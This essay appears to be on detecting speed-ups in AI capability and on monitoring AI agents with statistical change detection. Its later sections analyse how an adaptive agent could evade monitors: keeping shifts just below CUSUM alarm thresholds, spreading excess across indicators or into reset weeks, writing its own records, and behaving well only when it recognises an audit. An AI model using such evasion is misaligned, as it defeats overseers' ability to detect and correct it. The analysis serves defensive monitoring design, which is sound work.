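Anthropic reports that coding agents are now active in over twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as they were in late 2025. Other researchers can repeat this kind of count on public code as long as agents leave a recognisable trace. If a new default setting removed that trace, the measured share would fall even if agent use had not.

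Agents' own code may be even more useful. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's *orchestration code*, the program that connects a language model to its tools and controls when it acts, without running the agent. Old versions of open-source agents often remain available, so researchers could score them all with the same method and build a baseline that goes back years. The scores would measure the autonomy that developers build in, though users may allow an agent more or less.

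Anthropic also releases data from its Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by whether people hand over a task (*automation*) or work on it with the AI (*augmentation*). Poleg's *AI at Work* recalculates the automation share from these files, so outsiders can check the arithmetic or group the categories differently, but they still rely on Anthropic's choice of conversations and its classifications. Poleg's latest data point is from September 2025, which is old for a technology that changes this quickly.

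The Index also shows the risk of extrapolating from a short trend. After earlier reports showed people handing over more tasks, Anthropic found that collaborative use had risen again to just over half of conversations in the Claude app. Businesses that connect to Claude through its programming interface still used it mostly for automation. Total delegation could therefore rise if more work moved from the app to the interface, even if neither group changed its habits.

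Independent researchers sometimes get access to private data. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that three outside groups studied roughly 250,000 Claude conversations and found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks. METR received non-public information about internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Repeating either exercise every year with the same definitions would be more useful than a larger one-off study.

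### When the company controls the evidence

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to assess whether AI was speeding up its research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data over 11 weeks, and METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Few outsiders have had such access to an AI company.

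Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from the published results of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened, but readers have to trust its judgement because they cannot redo the analysis.

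Small differences in what a company publishes can matter near a warning threshold. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI that was still less than twofold. The private version also gave a central estimate just below two, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a possibility that the public wording gave readers little reason to suspect.

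Selective publication can hide a change even if every published number is correct. Suppose a company tracks ten equally noisy indicators and each month publishes only the lowest, most reassuring reading. On average, that reading will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the true level. If all ten indicators then rose by 1.5 standard deviations, the published reading would look about normal to anyone who assumed it was a fair sample. A company could also publish only the highest reading, since investors may be impressed by how much of its work AI does. Committing in advance to publish the same series on fixed dates would prevent both kinds of selection.

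### Short series and the ceiling at 100%

The figures for February and August fit a steady climb, an exponential rise or a sudden jump in June equally well. Monthly figures would help, but subtle changes would still take a long time to detect. If we allow a monthly series one false alarm every ten years on average, the approximations from the weekly-orders example give a delay of about six months for a step of one standard deviation and sixteen months for a step half that size. The definitions would also have to stay fixed for that long. OpenAI already warns that its usage figures miss some activity because its researchers' tools change so quickly, and a new default setting in Claude Code could double the rate of automatic approval overnight.

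A rise from under 1% to 26% is obvious without a statistical test. Later progress is harder to judge from the share, because a share cannot exceed 100%. Suppose that how hard tasks are for AI to lead follows a bell curve, and that AI advances along this curve at a constant speed. If the AI-led share rises from 1% to 26% in the first six months, it reaches 85% after a year and 99.7% after eighteen months. The half-yearly gains are 25, 59 and 15 points, then less than half a point. Judged by the share, progress would appear to surge and then stop, even though AI advanced at a constant speed.

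When AI leads nearly all the work, tracking the share that people still lead would show changes more clearly. A rise in the AI-led share from 99% to 99.9% means the share led by people has fallen by a factor of ten, from 1% to 0.1%. That smaller share is also noisier to measure, since 0.1% of a sample of 15,000 tasks is 15 tasks, and chance alone would typically move that count by about a quarter.

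The consequences can also keep growing after the AI-led share levels off. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for closer examination, and that people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. If agents did ten times as much work and people still reviewed only 50 records a week, the fraction of the agents' work that people see would fall to a tenth of its current level, even if the AI-led share stayed at 99%.

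## Detecting a speed-up in AI capability: a simulated test and a real one

If AI is doing a growing share of AI research, as the companies' figures suggest, AI capability may start to improve faster. Capability has been rising for years, so a monitor has to look for a change in the slope of the trend instead of a departure from a flat baseline. Researchers have used simulated data to measure both how long a detector takes to notice such a change and how often it gives a false alarm, which they have done for few other AI trends. Real speed-ups since 2024 have taken longer to detect than the simulated ones.

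### One scale for 38 benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly everything and later ones get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Epoch AI now uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

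The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's steepness determines how fast scores rise beyond that point. A computer then searches for the capability, difficulty and steepness values that best reproduce all the scores at once. Because many models were tested on several benchmarks, researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

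Ho and colleagues anchored the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts fairly close WinoGrande scores for the two models, 83% and 93%, but a harder benchmark can separate them widely. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

New results can change the capability estimates of old models. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. As higher scores arrive, refitting will revise those difficulty estimates and the capability estimates of the models that took the tests. A monitor should therefore save the series as it stood on each date. Otherwise, a break that nobody could have seen at the time may look obvious in hindsight.

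### Two to three months, with many false alarms

The detector fits two straight lines to the capability of the best models over time, one before a dividing date and one after, using the date that gives the best fit. It signals a speed-up if the second slope is more than a set multiple of the first.

Ho and colleagues tested the detector on simulated histories. In a typical one, 600 models appear between 2020 and 2030, each is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and capability starts to rise faster at the beginning of 2027. The detector receives only the benchmark scores. They tried speed-ups of 2, 4 and 8 times, varied the noise from half to four times a baseline level, and applied the speed-up to either all the models or only a quarter of them.

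In the illustrated run, the detector found a doubling about three months after it began. With baseline noise and all models affected, a doubling generally took two to three months to detect. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models sped up than when a quarter did. The size of the speed-up had little effect on detection time.

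Noise affects the delay as the theory of ramps predicts. In the weekly-orders example, the delay for a ramp was about (6 log γ / d²)^(1/3), where d is the slope measured in units of noise. Eight times as much noise makes d one-eighth as large and the delay four times as long.

By the same formula, however, the detector should find an eightfold speed-up nearly four times sooner than a doubling, because the eightfold speed-up adds seven times as much slope. It didn't, possibly because many of the alarms were due to chance. In artificial histories with no speed-up, the detector still signalled one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. When false alarms are this common, the detector will sometimes signal soon after a real speed-up by chance, whatever the size of the speed-up.

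Ho and colleagues conclude that the detector is useful for flagging possible speed-ups to investigate, but that people should combine it with other evidence. That seems right. Suppose a monitor initially puts the chance that progress has sped up at 10%, and the detector never misses a real speed-up. With a false-positive rate of 38%, an alarm raises that chance only to about 23%.

The meaning of the false-alarm rate also depends on the length of the window. A 38% chance of a false alarm over five years means one about every ten years on average, which many organisations would accept. The same chance over three months means one about every six months.

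Ho and colleagues call their method fairly ad hoc and suggest that sequential testing might do better. A rough calculation supports this suggestion. With five new models a month and their example noise level, a test designed for ramps could detect a doubling in two to three months with only one false alarm every ten years. A real test would be slower, because the calculation assumes that the monitor knows the old trend and each model's capability exactly, but fast detection doesn't have to bring frequent false alarms.

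Two features of the simulations may make detection look too easy. First, the published formula adds noise to the models' capability only before the speed-up, and if the code does the same, the later data are unrealistically clean. Second, the simulations leave out changes in how companies prepare for tests. Ho and colleagues found that models appeared 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks on which leading companies report results than on other benchmarks. That difference could be due to chance, but it is close to the 0.14 units that a doubling of the rate of progress adds in three months, so a new effort to do well on well-known benchmarks could look much like a doubling.

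### The speed-up of 2024

On real data, the detector places a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This speed-up of 1.95 times is just under the threshold of 2, so the detector would not have signalled it, even with more than a year of later data. If the rate of progress exactly doubles, the estimate will fall below that threshold about half the time, however much data there is. Catching doublings reliably requires a lower threshold, which means more false alarms.

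Choosing the break date to fit the data also makes false positives more likely. Suppose the true trend is a straight line with random scatter. A test for a bend at a date fixed in advance will wrongly detect one 5% of the time. If the analyst searches the middle 70% of the record and tests the date where the bend looks strongest, the error rate rises to as much as 19%. The analyst can correct for this with a stricter significance threshold, as researchers do in clinical trials when they look at the data repeatedly.

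Another solution is to judge each curve by how well it predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked their predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. On three of four measures, progress had clearly sped up. Two separate lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best reasoning models improve by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

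The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no speed-up, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared. The other three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models by trial and error. The speed-up may therefore have been narrower than the term "AI capability" suggests.

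Epoch AI's best fit also includes a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, and a jump can look like a change of slope. Suppose an index rises by 6 points a year, jumps by 4 points, and then continues at 6 points a year. If the analyst fits two lines that must meet at the jump, the second line will have a slope of about 12 points a year when there is one year of data after the jump, an apparent doubling. With two years of data, the slope will be about 9. A real change of slope would not fade like this, so a monitor should fit both a jump and a change of slope, and check whether the estimated speed-up shrinks as more data arrive.

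Combining data from several companies can also mislead. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 speed-up happened only at OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast and came to dominate the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up until late 2025. In this view, each company sped up once, when it began training reasoning models on a large scale. That could also explain the 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 that METR estimated in its autumn study of Anthropic. METR thought AI had probably caused much of that gain but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

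The Anthropic data may contain a jump as well. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader replotted METR's chart and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. There are too few models to tell from the data alone which description is right.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmarks measure finished models, while *pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before further training teaches it to solve problems or behave as an assistant. A lower loss means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) gives this record for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

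Two days later METR released an analysis of 13 of those models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots each model's loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code against its release date, then fits two straight lines with one break, which falls in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model that appears on the chart.

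The factor of seven is unreliable because the first slope is close to zero. If the loss had fallen by 0.016 a year before the break, the factor would be about ten, and if it had fallen by 0.039, four. METR now gives a range of four to ten depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The difference between the slopes, about 0.13 a year, is a steadier measure of what changed, because a small error in the first slope barely affects it.

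The data may also exaggerate the break. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into *tokens*, the small pieces they predict one at a time. GPT-4o uses longer tokens than GPT-4. If the new system divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 5% even if the model predicted the code equally well. That would hide some early progress and make the first line too flat. The post also reports that the set of test code is small and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the blogger doubts this.

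The break would also look less sharp on a chart of the best loss achieved so far, because part of the improvement would appear a year earlier. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.2, released between them, was little better than GPT-4.

Even if the break is real, AI may not have caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. One of OpenAI's leaders described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If two years of delayed gains arrived alongside nine months of normal ones, the underlying fall in loss would be only about 0.04 a year, and the fall should slow to roughly that rate once the delayed gains run out. If AI is speeding up research, the steep fall should continue or get steeper, so the next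 few models will provide better evidence than another analysis of the first 13.

Data from other companies help a little. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's curve starts flat, whereas Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026. That fits gw's explanation, but the companies measured loss on different text, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

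### Why the capability indexes missed it

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026. The reverse happened in 2024, when the capability index sped up while OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which scored 127 for capability, and o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, which scored 149 with about the same loss. Lorica attributes much of the difference to *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model tries problems and learns from its successes.

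Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best models overall, with a range from 35% to 75%. If this result carries over to the leading companies' private models, a monitor that followed only loss could miss about half of the progress.

To explain the missing break in 2026, METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer. The capability indexes let models write at length, so gains in this skill can raise scores while loss hardly changes. The balance between the two kinds of progress has shifted over time at OpenAI. This explanation is still a hypothesis from a short research note. Whether or not it is correct, anyone watching for a speed-up needs both measures and has to allow for the extra false alarms from watching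 two.

### Nine months until outsiders knew

OpenAI could measure the loss of its models before releasing them. Outsiders had to wait until November to detect a change that began in February. Any observer would have needed some of that time, because one good model is not enough to establish a trend, but METR needed only two days once it had the numbers. Pachocki explains that OpenAI hesitated to publish the figures because competitors could use them to see where it stands.

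The other speed-ups took longer to become public:

| Speed-up | Estimated start | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's capability scale, best models from any company | April 2024 | December 2025 | 20 months |
| Anthropic's internal capability index | October 2025 | November 2026 | 13 months |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | November 2026 | 9 months |

The first gap is an upper estimate, because METR had reported signs of a 2024 speed-up earlier in 2025, using another measure. It is still notable, because most of the benchmark scores were public all along and nobody had been running a detector on them. For the two company series, a better detector outside the company would have made no difference.

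A monitor should therefore add publication delay to detection delay. If a test needs three months of data and the company publishes once a year, the alarm could come up to 15 months after the change. Quarterly publication would cut that delay by up to nine months, far more than any improvement in the test could. Companies could also give the figures to an outside evaluator as soon as they have them, which would address the concern about competitors.

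### METR's task lengths

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon used to double about every seven months, and METR's researchers reported in 2025 that this might have shortened to four months during 2024. That would be a speed-up of 75%, but Epoch AI estimates 40%, starting in October 2024. Here too, the estimated speed-up depends on how the analyst fits the trend.

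*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

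The doubling time is steadier because an error that affects every task equally moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If METR had hired especially fast people for the longest tasks, a typical expert might need 32 hours for the tasks METR timed at 16. The horizon would then have doubled about every three months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

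The main difficulty in measuring AI capability is increasingly the need for long tasks. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but its test set had few tasks that long, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would have reached almost 70 hours by December. Measuring that requires many tasks that each take an expert nearly two working weeks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A speed-up is therefore most likely to go unnoticed when the tests are running out of long enough tasks, because a model that completes nearly every task gives little evidence of how long a task it could complete.

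### A test that mistakes a trend for a break

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looks instead for a change in how strongly models' scores on different benchmarks correlate. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the rest, a single general factor can explain most of the differences between them. On four benchmarks, this factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. Krakauer sees a pronounced structural break as reasoning models arrive, but acknowledges that the samples are too small for firm conclusions.

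The paper also applies a CUSUM to results from overlapping groups of models and compares it with CUSUMs of the same results in shuffled order. This version keeps a running total of each value's difference from the overall average, so the total grows large when low values cluster at one end of the record and high values at the other. The test indicates a break if few of the shuffled orders produce a total as large as the real order does.

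However, a steady trend also puts the low values at one end. If 20 values fall by the same amount each time, they contain no break, but only about one shuffled order in 92,000 gives a CUSUM as large as theirs. The test therefore shows only that the order of the values matters, which would also be true if the general factor had been weakening at a constant rate for years.

The overlapping groups cause false alarms even without a trend. Neighbouring groups that share most of their models give similar results, so high values cluster by chance. Shuffling destroys those clusters. Suppose each value is a simple average over four models, and each group drops one model and adds the next. In a long series with no change, a shuffling test with a nominal 5% error rate would find a break about three-quarters of the time.

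A sound test would compare the record with simulated histories that have the same steady trend and the same overlap between groups, but no break. The simulations should also include benchmarks reaching their ceiling. Once nearly every model scores above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and its scores stop correlating with scores on other tests. The general factor could weaken gradually because the tests have become too easy, even if the models are no more specialised.

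## A system that adapts to the alarm rule

Every delay calculated so far assumes that the size of the change doesn't depend on the alarm rule, which is reasonable for a worn machine or a flu outbreak. But an AI agent that loses its permissions after an alarm may learn to make changes too small to trigger one quickly, and a manager who wants to keep the agent running may do the same. Against such an *adaptive adversary*, the firm in the weekly-orders example can't guarantee that it will detect a change within a set number of weeks. It can still limit how much a change adds up to before the alarm, and that limit depends on how many false alarms the firm will accept.

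### A change that shrinks as false alarms become rarer

*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) studies an adversary who knows γ, the mean time to false alarm, and uses it to choose the size of the change. The paper covers data that arrive continuously, for which exact formulas exist. In 2026 Ramtin and colleagues extended the results to observations made at separate times, such as weekly counts.

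Under Lorden's law, the delay grows only with log γ, provided that D, the average evidence from one observation, stays fixed. An adversary who picks the change after the firm has set γ can make D smaller whenever γ is larger, so the law no longer applies.

The relevant quantity is instead the product γD, the average evidence the change would produce during the usual wait for a false alarm. There are three cases, illustrated using the firm's γ of 520 weeks (ten years) and the full CUSUM formulas.

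| γD as γ grows | Average delay | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Grows without limit | About log(γD) / D, a shrinking fraction of γ | Shift of 1 unit: γD is 260, delay 9 weeks |
| Approaches a constant | A fixed fraction of γ | Shift of 0.044 units: γD is 0.5, delay 293 weeks |
| Shrinks to zero | About γ itself | Shift of 0.01 units: γD is 0.026, delay 449 weeks |

Ramtin and colleagues call the adversary covert in the second and third cases, where the delay grows in proportion to γ instead of log γ. In the third case, the alarm comes hardly any sooner than it would if nothing had changed.

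For a shift in the average of bell-curve data, D is half the square of the shift, so γD stays constant if the shift is proportional to 1/√γ. With γ at 520 weeks, 1/√γ is 0.044 units, which is less than one extra order a week. The firm would wait an average of 0.563 times γ for the alarm, or 293 weeks, which is more than five and a half years. Ramtin and colleagues find similar square-root laws for a change in the scatter of bell-curve data and for a change in the average of exponentially distributed data, a common model of the waiting time between events.

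### Rarer false alarms, more accumulated harm

If the firm decides that one false alarm every ten years is too many and quadruples γ, the critical shift halves and the delay quadruples. The accumulated displacement, the shift times the delay, therefore doubles.

| Mean time to false alarm | Critical shift | Average delay | Extra orders before the alarm | Most extra orders from any constant shift |
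|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 weeks | 1.8 orders a week | 73 weeks | 128 | 175 |
| 520 weeks | 0.9 orders a week | 293 weeks | 257 | 350 |
| 2,080 weeks | 0.4 orders a week | 1,172 weeks | 514 | 700 |

A stricter limit on false alarms therefore permits more total harm. Halving the harm means accepting four times as many false alarms.

The last column is larger because a shift somewhat above the critical shift does more damage. The critical shift is where the delay starts to grow with γ. The most damaging shift is about 3.3/√γ by the 2025 formulas. For the firm, this is 0.145 units, or 2.9 orders a week. A shift of that size takes about 121 weeks to detect and adds about 350 orders before it is detected.

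That figure is also the best limit the firm can guarantee. If the firm tunes its CUSUM to a rise of 2.9 orders a week, no constant shift adds more than about 350 orders on average before the alarm. The agent would place more than 24,000 ordinary orders over the same 121 weeks, so the excess is under 1.5%. Whether that matters depends on what the agent is acquiring. A firm can tolerate 350 surplus boxes of printer paper, but perhaps not 350 new accounts that can make payments.

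Tuning matters more here than for an ordinary change. With a CUSUM tuned to a rise of one unit and the same γ, a well-chosen shift of about three orders a week adds around 550 orders. With this tuning, quadrupling γ nearly triples the harm instead of doubling it.

Keeping γ secret helps little. An adversary who misjudged γ by a factor of four would choose a shift half or twice the most damaging size, and would still add at least 90% as many orders as one who knew γ exactly.

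These totals count harm in proportion to the shift, so two extra orders a week for a year do as much damage as one a week for two years. Some harms grow faster. If damage rises with the square of the shift, total harm grows only with the logarithm of γ, and the system no longer gains by keeping its shift tiny.

Tiny shifts also stop being worthwhile if the adversary must first make up for a loss. In *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which someone secretly replaces an AI model with a modified one and collects a reward for each answer until a monitor detects the switch. They assume that the original model's answers would earn a negative reward on average, which can represent the cost of making the modification. The adversary's best modification is then the one with the most reward per unit of divergence from the original model,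 and it does not shrink as the monitor makes false alarms rarer. Cutting the chance of a false alarm from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the total reward, because the reward grows with the logarithm of the inverse of that chance. A firm may be able to create a similar burden, for example by requiring a written case for any new permission, even a small one.

### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the weekly counts are independent, but in practice one busy week often follows another. If the correlation between neighbouring weeks is 0.5 and halves with each further week, the total over a long period has three times the variance it would have if the weeks were independent. A CUSUM that ignores this gives a false alarm roughly every 95 weeks instead of every 520. Raising the threshold to restore the 520-week interval lets the worst constant shift add about 600 orders instead of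 350.

This model also gives the adversary only one series to influence, but an agent that can act through orders, refunds and new supplier accounts could add a little to each. If the firm watches ten independent indicators on separate charts, each with a γ of ten years, the guarantee allows 17.5 units of displacement on every chart, or 175 in total, and the firm gets about ten false alarms a decade. If the shifts are equal, adding all the evidence into one CUSUM cuts the worst total to about 55 units, with one false alarm a decade.

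Assuming a constant shift is less safe than it looks, because CUSUM resets to zero after low counts, so extra orders in an unusually quiet week may not raise the running total. If all the extra orders fell in such weeks, they could average about ten a week without making a CUSUM tuned to one unit raise the alarm any sooner. With the smaller tuning, the figure is about two a week. The firm should therefore keep a second total that never resets.

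The most fragile assumption is that the firm knows the normal level. A baseline estimated from one year of records has a standard error of 0.14 units, almost exactly the size of the most damaging shift. If the estimate were too high by that amount, the count would look normal even with the extra orders.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Its detectors don't require the user to know the distribution before or after the change. They compare the record with every candidate for an unchanging process and raise an alarm only when all of them fit badly. Saha and Ramdas prove that the false-alarm guarantee still holds and that, under suitable conditions, the detection delay is close to the best possible when false alarms are very rare. However, a wandering baseline remains a problem, and no such method can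 find a shift that was already present when the records began, because the record then contains no change.

### More information, from records the agent cannot shape

All these limits scale with the noise. If the standard deviation of the weekly count falls from 20 orders to 10, the worst constant shift adds about 175 orders instead of 350. The firm would get the same reduction by tolerating four times as many false alarms.

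To lower the limit, the firm needs information that explains some of the variation in its count, such as the production plan that determines how many parts it should be buying. For an indicator based on a sample, a larger sample also works. An auditor who plants 200 faulty drafts a week instead of 50 halves the noise in the share that staff miss. Collecting the same data more often does not help. If the firm splits its weekly count into seven daily counts, each count is less noisy in absolute terms, but the same ten years contain seven times as many observations. The two effects cancel, and the limit stays at 350 orders.

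A second series helps most when the agent cannot move it together with the first. Suppose weekly orders and weekly deliveries have a correlation of 0.9. If orders rise by one unit and deliveries do not, a joint test gains 2.6 points of evidence a week, against 0.5 for a test of orders alone. If the agent raises both by one unit, the joint test gains 0.53 points, barely more than the test of orders alone.

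*Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) develops joint tests for a harder case. In one simulated scenario, an enrichment plant secretly diverts a kilogram of highly enriched uranium about once every five shipments. Making the extra material would normally delay those shipments, so the plant raises its average power consumption by 1% to avoid a conspicuous delay. Part of the evidence moves from the delivery record to the electricity record. The paper finds that testing each record separately works much less well than testing them together, because the records depend on one another.

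None of this works if the agent writes every record. *Covert Vehicle Misguidance and Its Detection* (Tanaka, Sawada and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment in which researchers sent false GPS signals to a 65-metre yacht and steered it towards the wrong destination. A careful attack of this kind can look like the effect of currents and wind, and the crew can hardly detect it unless they have another reliable source, such as radar. The firm likewise needs records that the agent doesn't write, such as a bank statement, a supplier's invoice or a count of boxes in the warehouse. The count of deaths in Shipman's practice was a similarly independent check.

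A marker is unreliable if the watched party can easily remove it, as the decline of "delve" in scientific abstracts showed. Evidence from inside AI systems may also be weakening. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make these systems monitorable are declining.

### Audits that nobody can predict

Spreading a change over many weeks hides it from a count because each week's excess is small compared with the noise. This works much less well against an audit that can recognise a single improper order. Suppose the firm examines a random 1% of orders, about two a week, and an auditor can always tell whether the firm needed the purchase. On average, the audit catches the agent after 100 improper orders, whether it places one a week or ten. The best CUSUM allows more than three times as many against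 the worst constant shift. The audit's average also does not depend on γ or on an accurate baseline. However, an audit requires somebody to judge individual orders well, and it becomes less effective if each order is defensible and only the total is excessive.

The timing of audits matters when the watched party can choose when to break the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods, and an inspected party who can see how many inspections are left. A violation succeeds if there is no inspection in that period. Otherwise, the inspector catches it and the game ends.

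Suppose there are three inspections in twelve months and one intended violation. If both sides play optimally, the violator's average return is 55% of the gain from a successful violation when the penalty equals that gain, and 5% when the penalty is ten times the gain. These results come from von Stengel's general formula, which also allows for several violations, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material to collect enough for a bomb. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which an inspector seldom knows.

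The inspector does even better by publicly committing to a random schedule. The inspected party then acts legally as long as any inspections remain. Once it has seen the last one, nothing restrains it, so the firm should not set a fixed yearly number of audits that everyone can count down. If the firm makes a new random draw each week instead, no audit is known to be the last. Deterrence also requires a penalty that the inspected party wants to avoid. For an AI agent, that might be the loss of permissions, but some systems may not respond to this as a smuggler or a tax evader would. Random audits can still detect violations that they fail to deter.

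An audit loses its value if it looks different from ordinary work, because a system that recognises the test can choose to behave well only while it is being tested. For the same reason, the faulty drafts in Krueger's test of human overseers have to resemble real drafts. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2026) studies a monitor that probes for a change while an adversary watches for signs of probing. Keeping the probes hidden limits how many the monitor can use, but in numerical experiments they visibly improved detection even at moderate false-alarm levels.

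### Acting on the accumulated total

If harm builds up over time, the monitor can test the total directly. Tanaka and colleagues prove a simple version of this result. An attacker chooses a series of pushes in advance to move a vehicle far enough off course by a fixed time, and a detector sees the whole path afterwards. A constant small push is the hardest to detect, and the best test ignores the shape of the path and measures only how far the vehicle ends up from where it should be.

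The attacker should keep the push constant because evidence grows with the square of each deviation. Fifty-two extra units in a single week produce 1,352 points of evidence on average, while one extra unit a week for a year produces 26. Once the deviation is spread evenly, every week is equally informative, and the sum contains all the useful evidence.

The firm can run the same test on its yearly total of orders. If weekly orders are independent, this total has a standard deviation of 144 orders. An alarm at 237 orders above normal gives one false alarm every twenty years on average, and has an 80% chance of detecting 360 extra orders within the year, however the agent distributes them. If the agent hid ten extra orders a week in the gap that CUSUM's reset leaves, the yearly test would detect them about 97% of the time. It would usually miss two extra orders a week, so the firm should also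 keep a ten-year total.

Totalling orders over a longer period can detect a smaller weekly excess, but more harm builds up first. Over ten years, an 80% chance of detection requires about 1,140 extra orders, which is only 2.2 a week on average but three times as many as for one year. The yearly and ten-year tests therefore complement each other, and a CUSUM is still needed to detect a large, sudden change.

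Testing has to continue for as long as the agent keeps its permissions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) finds that continued monitoring with the power to revoke permission bounds the excess harm, while one-off certification does not.

### Adaptation without a plan

Selection can fill a record with changes just below the alarm threshold, which can look like the work of a calculating adversary. Suppose new habits appear by accident in the firm's agents, which have no information about the monitor. Half the habits raise weekly orders by one unit and half by a tenth of a unit, and staff correct each habit when a CUSUM tuned to it raises an alarm. The large habits last nine weeks on average and the small ones 170, so at any time about 19 small habits will be active for every large one. Each small habit also does nearly twice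 as much total harm as a large one before staff correct it.

Training can have a similar effect. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model at a task while penalising it for answers that differ too much from the original model's. Harris and colleagues prove that, with the right strength of penalty, this method produces the same model that the covert player in their game would choose. Developers may use the penalty only to preserve the model's useful skills, so a modified model that is hard to tell from its predecessor is weak evidence that anyone, or any system, was trying to hide something.

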